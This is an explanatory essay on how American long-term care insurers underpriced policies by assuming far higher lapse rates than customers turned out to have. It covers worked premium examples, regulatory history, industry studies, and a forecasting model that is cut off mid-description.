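# What decades of mispriced long-horizon insurance teach about forecasting slowly emerging risks

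## How decades-long insurance is priced

Long-term care insurance pays for a nursing home, assisted living or help at home when someone can no longer look after themselves. Some American insurers were already selling it in the 1970s. In 2021 about 4.9 million policies were in force and insurers paid more than $10.9 billion in claims, according to *Long-Term Care Insurance* by the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade body. The average buyer is 57 and a few collect benefits after turning 100, so an insurer has to project each batch of policies more than 50 years ahead, as the American Academy of Actuaries (2016) explained in *Understanding Premium Rate Increases on Private Long-Term Care Insurance Policyholders*.

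For years insurers charged too little for long-term care insurance. They had to set prices before they knew how many buyers would keep their policies, how long those people would live, how much care they would need and what the premiums would earn. Most of their estimates erred in the direction that lost them money, and they didn't have enough data to be sure of this until the late 2000s, according to the Chicago Fed's *The Risks of Pricing New Insurance Products* (2018). By then many customers were old and had paid premiums for decades. Insurers made related mistakes with life insurance and annuities. Anyone who forecasts a harm that builds up slowly faces a similar difficulty, and some of the harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) may build up this way.

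### Paying early for late claims

Car insurance is easier to price than insurance that lasts decades. The insurer sets a price for six months or a year, and most crashes lead to claims within that time. Injury lawsuits can take longer, but if claims are running 10% above forecast, the insurer usually finds out within about a year and charges more at the next renewal. A bad forecast therefore affects roughly one year's business.

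Long-term care insurance could in theory work the same way, with a price that followed each customer's risk from year to year. Few people would keep it, because the chance of needing care is small at 57 and large at 85, and the price would climb fastest when customers were living on pensions. Insurers therefore charge a level premium, which they base on the buyer's age at purchase and intend to keep the same for life. A level premium is too high for the risk in the early years and too low in the late ones. The early excess, with interest, pays for the late shortfall, which actuaries call prefunding.

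The insurer can't book that early excess as profit. It must set up a reserve, which is money held today against claims it expects to pay later. An actuary calculates the reserve by subtracting future premiums from future claims, with both discounted to today's money. Every term in that calculation is a forecast, so a reserve can satisfy every rule and still be far too small if the forecasts are wrong. The insurer holds one reserve for all customers, and no customer owns a share of it. As the ACLI describes it, the reserve pays only for people who keep up their premiums and then become chronically ill.

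Insurers intend a "level" premium to stay the same. Under most of these contracts, the insurer must renew the policy for as long as the customer pays, and it cannot charge one customer more because their health has declined. But it can raise the premium for a whole class of customers if the state's insurance regulator approves. Such a rise on policies already sold is called a rate increase.

### The inputs

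An actuary needs five kinds of forecast to set the price. The largest and most uncertain is morbidity, which covers how often policyholders will need care, for how long and at what cost. Deaths matter because the premiums of people who die without needing care stay in the pool. Interest matters far more than in ordinary health insurance. According to *Pricing Long Term Care* (Litow and Schmitz, 2003), written for candidates for the actuarial examinations, investment earnings on a policy sold to someone under 65 will often exceed a quarter of all the premiums collected. Expenses are the most predictable input, though they fall heavily at the start. In the early 2000s, a broker's commission was commonly 60% to 70% of the first year's premium.

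The remaining input is lapse, when a policyholder chooses to stop paying and the cover ends. Its effect on the price depends on when it happens. The insurer loses money on a customer who quits in the first year, before premiums have covered the commission, but gains from one who quits in year 12, having long since covered those costs and been overpaying for the risk. Actuaries care most about the ultimate lapse rate, the yearly share of policyholders they expect to lapse after the first few years.

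Lapse is a behavioral assumption, a forecast about what people will choose to do. It looks like the dullest item on the list.

### Why dropouts make the policy cheaper

Most long-term care policies have no cash value. Glenn Daily, who advises people buying insurance, explains in *Lapse-supported pricing* (2000) that early overpayments build up an internal fund, and a customer who drops the policy forfeits their share of it. The insurer knows that some people will drop out each year, so it counts on the forfeited money when it sets the premium, and everyone starts out paying less. Daily compares this with airlines overbooking flights, though he notes that most passengers know airlines do this.

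A policy is lapse-supported when the insurer has priced it so that money forfeited by people who drop out pays part of the benefits of those who stay. Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald (2024), in *Lapse-Supported Life Insurance and Adverse Selection*, apply the term only when the insurer forecasts this gain at the outset and uses it to lower the premium. An insurer that pays leavers nothing and keeps the gain when it arrives does not meet their definition. An insurer that has lowered the premium loses money if more customers keep their policies than it forecast.

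One example is a life policy for a 35-year-old man that pays £250,000 when he dies or turns 100, with no cash value. At 3% interest, it costs £3,744 a year if the insurer assumes no lapses, £2,322 if it assumes that 3% of policies lapse each year, and £1,586 if it assumes 6%. An insurer that charged £1,586 and then had no lapses would lose 136% of the value of the premiums it collected. An outsider could not spot this danger from the price, because the same premium could reflect optimistic assumptions about lapses, interest, or both.

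The company's incentives also turn odd. Any other insurer wants loyal customers, but this one does better when people leave.

Actuaries knew early that profits could depend on how many customers would drop their policies decades later. In *Risks of Lapse-Supported Products* (1987), a Society of Actuaries panel discussion, Philip Gold priced a Canadian life policy with a fixed premium and no cash value. He expected a profit of $3.84 per $1,000 of cover if the ultimate lapse rate, the share of customers who quit each year after the early years, was 2%. When he ran the usual check and made every lapse rate 10% smaller, the profit fell only to $3.18. Gold pointed out that this check lowered the ultimate rate only to 1.8%, and that the loss was partly offset because fewer people quit in the expensive first years. With an ultimate rate of zero, the policy lost just over $5, while at 5% it made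 $10.49. The right figure depended on what customers would do 20 or 30 years later, so Gold suggested that the panel meet again in about 30 years to find out.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people buy the same long-term care policy on the same day. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that nobody dies and the insurer has no expenses. Buyers pay premiums at the start of each of the first 25 years, and the insurer earns 6% a year on its investments. Nobody claims during those years, and at the end of them each buyer who still has cover costs the insurer $40,000.

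Let s be the share of buyers who stay from one year to the next, and let v = 1/1.06, today's value of a dollar due in a year. For each original buyer, the insurer expects to owe C × s^25 after 25 years, where C is $40,000, and in today's money that is C(sv)^25. On the other side, a premium of P due after t years comes only from the share s^t who are still paying, and it is worth P(sv)^t today. The price is right when the two sides match:

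P = C(sv)^25 / Σ(sv)^t, summed over t = 0 to 24

If 5% of policyholders lapse each year, s is 0.95. The numerator is then $2,585 and the denominator is 9.01, so the premium is about $287 a year. If 1% lapse each year, the numerator is $7,249 and the denominator is 12.40, so the premium is about $585. If nobody lapsed, the premium would be about $688.

The $287 and $585 premiums differ only because of a guess about how many buyers will drop their policies. At $287, a buyer who pays all 25 premiums has contributed about $16,700, including interest, and collects $40,000. The other $23,300 comes from buyers who dropped their policies.

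The formula also shows why a company that wants a low price is tempted to assume a high lapse rate. The numbers s and v appear only as a product, so a 5% lapse rate has the same effect on the premium as raising the insurer's return from 6% to about 11.6%. Haçarız and colleagues derive the general version, in which lapses on a policy without cash value act as extra interest. They add that the equivalence holds only for the price, since managing lapse risk is very different from managing investments.

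Now let the insurer charge $287, expecting 5% to lapse, while in fact only 1% do.

| For 1,000 buyers | Plan (5% lapse) | Outcome (1% lapse) |
|---|---|---|
| Still covered after 10 years | 599 | 904 |
| Yearly premium income at that point | $172,000 | $259,000 |
| Claims paid so far | none | none |
| Money in the fund | $3.29 million | $3.85 million |
| Still covered after 25 years | 277 | 778 |
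| Claims due after 25 years | $11.1 million | $31.1 million |

After ten years, premium income is 51% above plan, the fund is 17% above plan, and the insurer has not paid a single claim. A manager who reads only those figures will correctly conclude that customers like the product, but the fund will eventually cover less than half of what the company owes.

The reserve calculation gives only a faint warning. Under the original plan, the insurer should hold about $5,500 for each person still covered after ten years. With 904 people instead of 599, that comes to $4.98 million, and the fund is $1.13 million short. But this calculation corrects only the head count and still assumes that 5% of the remaining policyholders will leave each year. If an actuary also corrects the forecast for the remaining 15 years, the insurer needs $10.46 million and the gap is $6.6 million, about six times what the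 first calculation shows. According to Litow and Schmitz, American reserve rules in the early 2000s worked similarly, with insurers recognizing the extra policyholders as they accumulated and having to add to reserves each time.

The error is less completely hidden in real policies than in this example. Claims start within a few years and spread over decades, and deaths shrink the group under any assumption, but the mistake is in the same direction.

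### What waiting costs

The insurer can make up the shortfall by raising premiums, but only on future payments. The longer it waits, the fewer payments remain and the more interest it has missed on money it never collected. The next table gives the level premium that restores balance in the example, for different starting dates.

| When the insurer starts charging the corrected premium | New yearly premium | Multiple of $287 |
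|---|---|---|
| At the outset | $585 | 2.0 |
| After 5 years | $747 | 2.6 |
| After 10 years | $1,040 | 3.6 |
| After 15 years | $1,660 | 5.8 |
| After 20 years | $3,592 | 12.5 |

A customer who bought at 57 for $287 would owe nearly $3,600 a year at 77. These figures are also too optimistic, because they assume that nobody drops their policy when the price rises. Some people will, which helps the insurer in one way, because it keeps the premiums they have already paid. But those who leave may well be the healthier customers, as the American Academy of Actuaries points out, and those who remain would then cost more on average.

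The same thing has happened with real policies. At first companies mostly asked for smaller increases than they needed, because these were easier on customers and easier to get past state regulators. As insurers and regulators reduced or delayed the needed increases, larger ones became necessary, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The State of Long-Term Care Insurance* (2025). The approval process can also cause delay. If a state takes an extra year to decide, or grants half of what the insurer asked for, the insurer will probably ask for another increase.

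### How insurers check their guesses

The standard check is an experience study, which compares what policyholders did with what the insurer assumed. The analyst chooses a period, counts the policies exposed to the risk and the lapses, deaths or claims that occurred, and divides the actual number by the expected one. In the worked example, the insurer expects 50 lapses in the first year and sees 10, a ratio of 20%, so on paper the mistake is visible after twelve months. The ratio stays at 20% in every later year.

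The ultimate lapse rate is hard to measure in practice. By definition it appears only after policies have been in force for some years, and first-year lapses are a poor guide to it. Litow and Schmitz also reported that most companies did not track lapses and deaths separately. These companies knew only that a policy had ended, so they estimated lapses by subtracting the deaths that a mortality table predicted. If 3% of policies end in a year and the table predicts that 2% end in death, the estimated lapse rate is 1%. If the table predicts 1%, the estimate doubles to 2%. Some companies also recorded a lapse when a customer had switched to better coverage or used up all their benefits.

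Studies that pool many companies' data solve some of this, but the data is often old. Several studies that insurers and regulators rely on use data from more than ten years ago, according to *Experience Studies Enter a New Era for Life Insurance* (2025), by the industry research group LIMRA. LIMRA and the Society of Actuaries, which now run such studies together, want to cut the data's age to five years.

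If an insurer with 1,000 policies expects 50 lapses and sees 40, the difference could easily be chance. Chance can't explain the same 20% shortfall at an insurer with 100,000 policies, which expects 5,000 lapses and sees 4,000. Actuaries use the term credibility for the weight a body of data deserves against a prior assumption. That weight should rise with the number of policies and fall as results become more erratic, according to the glossary entry *credibility* from the insurance reference publisher IRMI. When an actuary's own data deserve only part of the weight, the rest goes to data from another company, an older product or the general population.

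This is reasonable, and it gives outside data a great deal of influence. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013) requires American actuaries to use outside data that resemble the business in question, and they should leave out data that they cannot adjust to fit. The standard leaves much to judgment, and in some situations an actuary may give a company's own data full, partial or no weight without a rigorous model. For a new product, there may be no similar data. In the early years of long-term care insurance, companies based their lapse forecasts on other kinds of insurance, whose customers turned out to drop their policies at much higher rates.

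People mostly drop policies in the early years and file claims in the late ones, so an insurer can trust its lapse data long before it can trust its claims data. The American Academy of Actuaries therefore warns that an insurer that waits to raise rates until each product has enough claims of its own to justify an increase may end up asking for a much larger one, from customers less able to afford it.

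## Long-term care insurance before 2000, when insurers expected buyers to drop out

Few companies sold long-term care insurance before 1986. By June 1990 more than 130 companies had sold about 1.6 million policies, and buyers took out another 800,000 in the next 18 months. These figures come from *Long-Term Care Insurance: High Percentage of Policyholders Drop Policies* (1993), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The companies had to forecast how many customers would still be paying after 20 years, though almost nobody had owned a policy that long. The biggest sellers expected most customers to have stopped paying by then.

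### Ten percent a year

The actuary Gordon Trapnell (1989), in *Need for reduced paid-up nonforfeiture values in long-term-care insurance policies*, reported that many insurers assumed at least 10% of policyholders would lapse each year. He calculated how many people who bought at 65 would still have cover at 85, when they were most likely to need it. Ignoring deaths, 7% would still be covered with an ultimate lapse rate of 10%, and 53% with a rate of 2.5%. (A flat 10% a year would leave 12%, so he probably assumed heavier lapses in the first years.) Counting deaths, the shares were 4% and 28%, so an insurer that priced for 10% and got 2.5% would have seven times as many 85-year-old customers as it had planned for.

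Trapnell worried mainly about the people who dropped out. He wrote that old people stop paying because they lose track of their bills, the spouse who handled the money dies, or the money runs out, and that they then lose everything they have prepaid. He wanted lawmakers to require a nonforfeiture benefit, which is something of value that customers keep after they stop paying. His version was a smaller policy that stayed in force for life. Such a benefit would also have made it less dangerous to misjudge how many customers would drop out, because an insurer can't count on money that those customers don't forfeit.

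He also said that some consultants advised insurers to use "optimistic assumptions", since they could always raise premiums later. If the increase was large enough, the insurer would either collect the money it needed or lose so many customers that it no longer had to pay their claims.

The GAO reviewed the actuarial memoranda that five insurers had submitted to justify their prices to state regulators in Arizona, Florida and Wisconsin. Together the five had sold more than half of all individual policies in the country. The auditors had no access to company records, so they could not verify the numbers in the memoranda. On average, the insurers expected about 50% of buyers to let their policies lapse within five years and about 65% within ten.

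The forecasts behind those averages differed widely. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from the GAO, and the last two are calculated by applying each company's yearly rates for 10 and 20 years.

| Company | Forecast first-year lapse rate | Forecast ultimate lapse rate | Buyers still covered after 10 years | Buyers still covered after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 5% | 53% | 32% |
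| B | 20% | 6% | 39% | 21% |
| C | 16% | 4% | 47% | 31% |
| D (includes deaths) | 25% | 15% | 15% | 3% |
| E (includes deaths) | 25% | 11% | 23% | 7% |

Companies D and E counted deaths as lapses, so their rates overstate how many customers they expected to quit. A group of actuaries advising state regulators assumed at the time that 2.4% of policyholders would die each year. Subtracting this still leaves D with an ultimate lapse rate of about 13% and E with almost 9%. Company C's forecast of 4% was the lowest of the five, but it was still too high. The industry-wide lapse rate from 2008 to 2011 was 3.6%, even including policies in their early years, when lapse rates are high, according to LIMRA and the Society of Actuaries' *U.S. Long-Term Care Insurance Persistency* (2016).

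### Borrowed from Medigap

The five companies told the GAO that insurers had based their high lapse assumptions mainly on Medigap, which pays health costs that Medicare, the federal program for people over 65, leaves to the patient. The choice was natural because both products covered health costs for people of similar ages.

Trapnell had already called Medigap "an absurd model" for regulating long-term care insurance. Medigap customers build up little value in their policies, so they lose little by dropping them, while long-term care customers have more to lose the longer they keep theirs. Trapnell was writing about what customers who dropped their policies deserved to get back, but his argument is an equally good reason to expect fewer customers to drop out.

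By 1993 there was some evidence on this. The five insurers had forecast an average first-year lapse rate of 19.4%, but the actual average was 14.6%, and it was 13.2% in the second year. The first-year gap did not hurt the insurers, because they lost money on customers who quit that early. The danger was in the later years, but only two of the five could give the GAO more than two years of actual lapse data. The Health Insurance Association of America (HIAA), a trade group, had figures from 26 insurers, excluding the first 18 months of each policy. Terminations in this group averaged about 8.5% in 1992.

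Many of the people counted in such lapse figures had not given up long-term care insurance. HIAA surveyed about 800 people who had ended a policy between October 1989 and March 1993. Of these, 23% had replaced it with another company's policy, 21% had replaced it with a newer one from the same company, and 7% had died. Only 26% said they had trouble affording the premiums. Insurers were improving their policies quickly in those years, so customers had good reason to switch to better ones. An actuary who projected the resulting lapse rate over 20 years was in effect assuming that customers would keep switching into their eighties.

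### Who checked the forecasts

Regulators in the three states the GAO studied did not routinely check lapse forecasts before approving a policy or its price, and they rarely asked insurers for data on actual lapses. One regulator said the state could demand the data only when an insurer first filed a policy or asked for a rate increase. State regulators write model rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and each state may adopt or ignore them. The NAIC had approved a model rule requiring insurers to report actual lapse rates, and by May 1993, 13 states had adopted it, including Arizona and Wisconsin.

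The GAO urged more states to follow, mainly to protect people who lost their coverage. It mentioned that insurers might raise premiums, pricing out some customers, if fewer people lapsed than forecast. But Congress had asked about policyholders who dropped out, so a lapse rate below forecast seemed good because fewer people would lose coverage.

Regulators also had little to compare a filing with. In about 1989 Mark Peavy, then at Florida's insurance department, tried to compare the 30 or 40 long-term care filings on his desk. Prices for similar policies differed by about four to one, he recalled in a conference session recorded in the Society of Actuaries' *Long-Term-Care Valuation Issues* (1992). By the time of the session he worked for the NAIC, and he had asked the states how they judged whether premiums and reserves were adequate. Few replied, and those that did said, in essence, that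 they were still in the "infancy stage". The NAIC had also tried out a form for insurers to report their experience, but hardly any came back with data. Mary Ann Brown, a consultant, told the same session that she had seen companies where anywhere from 5% to 25% of policyholders lapsed or died each year.

Stephen Atkins, of the insurer UNUM, raised a different doubt there. If 5% or 10% of customers leave every year, he said, then after 20 years those who remain may be very different from the general population on whom insurers had based their claims forecasts. He thought most companies' pricing models did not explicitly account for this. If healthy people were more likely to leave, even an insurer that correctly predicted a high lapse rate would be left with a sicker group of customers.

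Regulators asked the Society of Actuaries in December 1990 for help in setting reserves, but the Society did not deliver a final report until 1995. Its task force proposed that insurers setting reserves assume a lapse rate of at most 8% a year, and at most 80% of the rate they had used in pricing. An insurer that priced at 10% could therefore reserve at 8%. The existing model rule was stricter, because its 8% limit included deaths. After 20 years, a 10% lapse rate leaves 12% of buyers still insured, an 8% rate leaves 19%, and a 2% rate leaves 67%, so the new limit protected an insurer against only a small part of the possible error.

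The Society of Actuaries' *Long-Term Care (LTC) Insurance Valuation Methods Task Force Report* (1995) records a public debate among actuaries about this limit. Some had written to the task force that lapses would run much higher, and others that they would run much lower. Larry Rubin, speaking from the floor, said that lapses had been lower than many actuaries expected, and that the first industry study might have significantly overstated them by counting customers who moved to a better policy. He suggested surveying companies before settling on 8%. Peggy Hauser, a task force member, said his points were well taken. She said the limit did not mean the task force was condoning an ultimate lapse rate of 10%, adding, "Clearly, we don't think that will occur." Her colleague William Bigelow considered the question still open, and noted that a company expecting fewer lapses was free to assume fewer.

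### The minimum loss ratio

A company that assumed fewer lapses had to charge more, which was awkward under one of the main consumer protections of the time, the minimum loss ratio. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in benefits. For long-term care insurance, regulators measured it over the whole life of the policies, discounting both premiums and benefits to present value. Most states required a forecast ratio of at least 60%, and New Jersey, New Mexico, New York and Wisconsin required 65%, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Trends in Long-Term-Care Product Design and Pricing Issues* (1999).

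The rule stopped insurers from overcharging but not from undercharging. A lower price raises the ratio of benefits to premiums, so a badly underpriced policy could pass easily.

The minimum loss ratio also made it hard to charge for a safety margin. In the earlier worked example, a 5% lapse rate gave a premium of $287 a year before expenses. With a minimum loss ratio of 60%, the insurer could charge at most $478. Suppose its actuary thought 5% was the most likely rate but wanted a price that would still work at 3%, which was $691. On the 5% forecast, benefits would be only 42% of premiums, and the state would reject the policy. The actuary could get $691 approved only by filing 3% as the forecast, and in 1990 there was little data to support it. Bartley Munson, a consulting actuary who chaired the reserve task force, said that some regulators were troubled when a company's lapse assumption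 suddenly dropped, perhaps by half, from its first filing (Society of Actuaries, *Current Directions in Long-Term Care*, 1995).

Cautious insurers also could not expect much reward. Robert Yee, an actuary in General Electric's long-term care business, complained in 1999 that loss ratio rules held back the companies that were doing well: "There's no upside whereas if something goes wrong, you get hit." He had an interest in looser rules, but he was right that an insurer took the loss if its forecast proved too optimistic and could keep little of the gain if it proved too cautious. In their 2000 model rule, regulators replaced the loss ratio test for new policies.

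### Commissions and competition

Commissions, underwriting, administration, taxes and profit all came out of the 40% of premiums that did not have to go to benefits, so not all of it was available as a safety margin. The five insurers the GAO examined paid agents an average of about 60% of the first year's premium and 13% of the second's. Andrew Herman, a consulting actuary who spoke at the same Society of Actuaries session as Yee, said that by 1999 brokers typically received about 75% in the first year and 15% in later years. In states that required 65% of premiums to go to benefits, companies often cut commissions to keep a product profitable.

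Insurers defended the high first-year payments by saying that the policies were hard to sell. Customers found them complicated and expensive, and many wrongly believed that Medicare covered long-term care. But an agent who earns more than four times as much on a new policy as on a renewal has a reason to persuade existing customers to switch policies, a practice the industry calls churning. The NAIC recommended that the first-year commission be no more than twice the second-year one. By May 1993, only two states had adopted this limit, and seven others had a variation of it.

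Churning may also have distorted the lapse data, because each switch to another company's policy was a lapse for the company that lost the customer. Thomas Foley, an actuary with North Dakota's insurance department, raised the possibility in an interview with The Actuary (1997), the Society's newsletter, though he said he had seen no real evidence of it. In the HIAA survey, 44% of people who ended a policy had replaced it, which suggests that switching was common, but the survey can't show how much of it agents caused.

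Competition also worked against higher prices. Gary Corliss, an executive at a reinsurer, said in the same interview that everyone had started from the same public studies while watching what other insurers offered. Companies redesigned their products so often that Herman estimated a policy's shelf life at about two years. Roger Martin of UNUM wondered how they could collect experience with so many variations on sale. Yee told the same audience that some companies were "knowingly lowballing price" and that regulation wasn't stopping them. Morris Snow, who had watched the business for about 12 years, said that risks, regulation and complexity kept increasing while prices stayed the same or fell, and he was still trying to work out why.

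Herman advised against a practice he had seen at one company, where the actuary used one set of assumptions for filing, another for pricing and a third for reserves, with no real relation between them.

A mandatory nonforfeiture benefit, much like the one Trapnell had wanted, could have limited the damage, and the NAIC added one to its model law in June 1993. But the benefit raised the price of a policy, in many cases by as much as 50%, and about 90% of buyers turned it down when insurers offered it as an option in 1994. By 1995, Munson said, the idea was "dead in the water" and no state had made the benefit compulsory.

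### The right to raise premiums

Insurers could tolerate doubtful forecasts partly because they could ask for a rate increase. Brian Reid, an actuary at the insurer Travelers, tested how much this option was worth, and the Society of Actuaries' *Long-Term Care* (1993) gives his results. His model policy earned a 15% return if everything went to plan. When he halved the number of customers who lapsed or died each year and kept premiums fixed for life, the return fell to 10%. With the same halving but premium increases of 15% in years 4 and 7 and 10% in years 10 and 13, which together raise the premium by 60%, the return was 20%.

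Reid was arguing against a proposal to ban rate increases. He warned that real results would be worse than his test showed, because it left out the healthy customers whom each increase would drive away. Even so, the test helps explain why a wrong lapse forecast did not frighten people. On paper, an insurer that overestimated how many customers would leave could end up richer, as long as regulators granted the increases and customers paid them.

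Customers could not always pay the higher premiums. Foley described a company that had sold a large block of policies in the mid-1980s and was raising premiums by 40% a year. The average premium had gone from $900 in 1987 to more than $7,000, and he expected it to pass $10,000 with the next increase. He thought the product had no future if this became normal practice. Under a revised professional standard that took effect in June 1999, actuaries were not to rely on future premium increases to justify unrealistic assumptions. Almost ten years earlier, Trapnell had reported that consultants were recommending this practice.

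### The case for the insurers

Insurers could fairly say that they had no better numbers. A Society of Actuaries committee began gathering data from companies in 1987. Corliss, who led the work, pointed out that life insurance had 200 years of mortality tables and long-term care insurance had nothing similar. The committee's first report, the *Long-Term-Care Intercompany Study*, came out in January 1995 and covered ten insurers' experience from 1984 to 1991. The second, covering 14 insurers that held about 60% of the premiums in force, came out in 2000, but its data ended in 1993. Corliss said adding two years of data seemed to have taken "eons". Busy volunteers did much of the work, and several companies had rebuilt their record systems between the reports. An actuary pricing a policy in 1999 therefore had published industry data only up to 1991.

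The limited data available also seemed to support high lapse rates. Regulatory filings from about 100 companies for 1993 showed individual policies lapsing at about 14% in the first year and 10% by the fourth. The second industry study found an overall rate of 12%. Its results by policy year appear in the Society of Actuaries' *1984-1993 Intercompany Experience Study*, which counts each policy once for every year the study observed it.

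| Policy year | Policies observed | Lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,069,648 | 15.0% |
| 2 | 723,661 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 504,159 | 9.2% |
| 4 | 308,176 | 9.2% |
| 5 | 153,373 | 11.9% |
| 6 | 53,303 | 14.9% |
| 7 | 21,284 | 10.2% |
| 8 | 5,900 | 5.4% |
| 9 | 1,844 | 3.6% |

An actuary who weighted these rows by credibility would have relied on the first four, which suggest an ultimate rate of about 9%, and given little weight to the last two. The last two were much closer to the truth, but they rested on fewer than 8,000 of the study's 2.8 million observations. An assumption of 10% looks only slightly high compared with 9%, and on this evidence it was an understandable choice in 1989.

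The defense is weaker for policies priced in the mid-1990s, because by then the known flaws in the data mostly led to overestimates of future lapses. Customers who traded up to better policies counted as lapses, which may explain the odd rise in lapses in years 5 and 6. When the committee previewed its second study, Michael Abroe said that some companies could not tell a death from a lapse (Society of Actuaries, *A Review of Current Long-Term-Care Insurance Studies*, 2000). Patricia Fay, who analyzed the lapses for the committee, agreed that companies underreported deaths but thought that separating them out would make little difference. She had also found that people who bought in later years generally lapsed less than earlier buyers had after holding their policies for the same length of time.

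There were also direct signs that customers were keeping their policies longer than insurers had expected. Michael Aloisio of John Hancock said in 1995 that low lapse rates tended to show up at the bigger companies, such as American Express, which had 28% of the individual market. He had not yet seen an insurer ask for a rate increase because of them. In 1997 Foley said that more than one company had asked to raise premiums because customers were staying longer than expected, even though claims were not running badly. Munson said in the same interview that an insurer can learn "pretty early on what persistency looks like", and advised companies to change prices before the problem became too large to control.

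Inexperience also doesn't excuse insurers for leaving so little margin for error. If nobody knew whether the ultimate lapse rate would be 2% or 10%, insurers had reason to charge enough to survive 2%, though the loss ratio rule and competition for sales made this hard. This doesn't settle whether they believed their lapse assumptions or knew they were too high. By June 1999, Herman was telling actuaries that some companies had ultimate lapse rates as low as 2%. If they had priced at 10%, he said, "there's really going to be a deficiency in the premiums."

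## Long-term care insurance after 2000 and the slow change in assumptions

In 2003 LIMRA asked more than 80 long-term care insurance executives what would most affect the product's profits over the next five to ten years. Their top answer was how long customers kept their policies, according to *Long-Term Care Insurance Persistency Experience* (Purushotham, Douglas and Weston, 2004). Few companies had worried about this when they entered the business. For *Exiting the Market*, a study for the US health department, Cohen, Kaur and Darnell asked executives at 25 insurers that later quit the business which risk had looked greatest at entry. Eight named claims, and only one named lapses and interest rates.

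### Observed and assumed lapses

LIMRA and the Society of Actuaries have pooled companies' lapse data in joint studies that begin with the years 2000 and 2001. The table below compares their results with the ultimate lapse rates that six insurers assumed when pricing new policies. The assumed rates come from the Society of Actuaries' *The SOA Pricing Project* (2016), whose main author was the actuary Robert Eaton.

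| Period | Observed, all policies | Observed, individual policies | Observed, late policy years | Assumed ultimate rate on new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1999 | 7.6% | | | |
| 2000–2001 | 5.4% | 4.2% | | 2.8% (in 2000) |
| 2002–2004 | 5.2% | 4.3% | about 2% | |
| 2005–2007 | 3.8% | 2.7% | | 1.1% (in 2007) |
| 2008–2011 | 3.6% | 2.0% | about 1.5% | |
| 2014 | | | | 0.7% |

Fourteen companies supplied data for 2000–2001. *Long-Term Care Insurance Persistency Experience* (Purushotham and Muise, 2006) covered 2002–2004, also with data from 14 companies. About three quarters of that data came from individual policies and the rest from group coverage that people buy through an employer. For 2008–2011, LIMRA and the Society of Actuaries had data from 20 companies with almost 70% of the market.

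The overall lapse rate in 2008–2011 was 30% lower than in 2002–2004, and LIMRA (2016) announced that more consumers were keeping their policies. Part of the drop occurred because people mostly quit in the early years, and the policies in the data were getting older after sales collapsed. Individual policies in their first five years fell from 53% of the individual data in 2005–2007 to 25% in 2008–2011.

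A change in the mix of group and individual coverage hid some of the fall in lapse rates. The rate for individual policies fell from 4.3% to 2.0%, while group coverage lapsed at 4.5%. These two rates average 3.6% only if group members made up about 64% of the lapse data, although the study reports that they made up 36% of the whole sample. The same calculation gives a group share of about 30% in the two previous studies. With that share, the overall rate for 2008–2011 would have been below 3%.

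Companies were also still recording some deaths as lapses. In 2008–2011, they reported only 75% to 81% of the deaths that a standard mortality table predicted among customers over 80, so true lapse rates at those ages were probably even lower than reported.

The 1.1% lapse rate that insurers assumed in 2007 is best compared with the rate in late policy years, because the 3.8% they observed in 2005–2007 includes customers in their first years and the assumed rate doesn't. In 2000 the six insurers assumed a late-year rate of 2.8%, when the true figure was 2% or less. By 2007 they assumed less than the published late-year rate, so their prices for new policies reflected the evidence.

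Other insurers probably took longer. The six companies volunteered for the study, and all had sold the insurance continuously for at least 15 years, so the study leaves out insurers that priced badly and quit. Cohen and colleagues put the industry's typical ultimate lapse assumption at 4% in the 1990s, 3% in the 2000s and 0.5% by about 2012.

Published data did little to speed up the change in assumptions. The figures for 2008–2011 appeared in 2016. The next joint study, Shaughnessy and Tewksbury's *Individual Long-Term Care Policy Persistency* (2021), covered 2000 to 2016 and came out five years after its data ended. Its 18 companies collected about 80% of the industry's premiums in 2016, but it excluded group coverage because a few insurers held most of it and readers could have identified them. Shaughnessy and Tewksbury also warned that companies had probably recorded some deaths as lapses,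 especially in the earlier years.

The error remaining in 2000 still mattered, though it may look small next to the 10% of the late 1980s. In the earlier worked example, an assumed lapse rate of 2.8% gives a premium of about $430 a year, while 0.7% gives about $614, or 43% more.

### Claims came later

The six insurers changed their other assumptions too, and nearly every change made the policy more expensive.

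| Assumption for new policies | 2000 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year lapse rate | 8.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Claim costs, compared with 2000 | | 17% higher | 54% higher |
| Death rates, compared with 2000 | | 10% lower | 28% lower |
| Investment return | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Average premium (2000 = 100) | 100 | 125 | 215 |

Premiums rose partly because costs were higher and partly because insurers wanted a higher return. Over the same period they raised the return they wanted on a new policy from 10% to 25%, because they now thought the business was riskier.

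Insurers corrected their lapse forecasts first and their claims forecasts later. Between 2000 and 2007 they cut the ultimate lapse rate they assumed by more than half and raised assumed claim costs by 17%. Between 2007 and 2014 the assumed lapse rate was already too low to fall much further, and they raised assumed claim costs by another 32%. The evidence arrived in the same order. In 2014 insurers had about 70 times as much claims data on the oldest customers as in 2000, and almost six times as much as in 2007. Eaton estimates that credibility rose more than eightfold from 2000 to 2014, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data.

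### How the Pricing Project made its forecast

Eaton and his committee wanted to know how likely policies priced in 2000, 2007 or 2014 were to need a rate increase, given only what insurers knew in the year of pricing. Each of the six companies supplied its best estimates, its safety margin and the amount of data behind its figures. The Society averaged the answers to represent one typical insurer for each year.

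In the model, the premium equals the best estimate of claims plus the safety margin, which was 5.1% in 2000, 7.1% in 2007 and 11.3% in 2014. The model leaves out expenses and profit and sets interest at zero. It simulates many futures, with two random draws in each.

One draw sets claim costs for the whole simulation. The modelers assumed that true costs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on the insurers' estimate. The curve narrowed as insurers gathered more data. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the center, was 31% of the estimate in 2000, 16% in 2007 and 9% in 2014. If the draw is 1.2, every claim on every policy in that simulation costs 20% more than expected.

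The other draw sets the lapse rate. It comes from a beta distribution, which keeps values between 0 and 100%, centered on the assumed rate. The distribution's width depends on its sample strength, roughly the number of policies insurers would need to have observed to justify that width. The modelers set the sample strength at 1,900 for 2000, 9,000 for 2007 and 11,000 for 2014, largely on their own judgment. Again, one draw covers everyone, so if lapses are low in the first year of a simulation, they stay low throughout.

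If the premiums in a simulation don't cover the claims, the model counts a rate increase and records how large it has to be.

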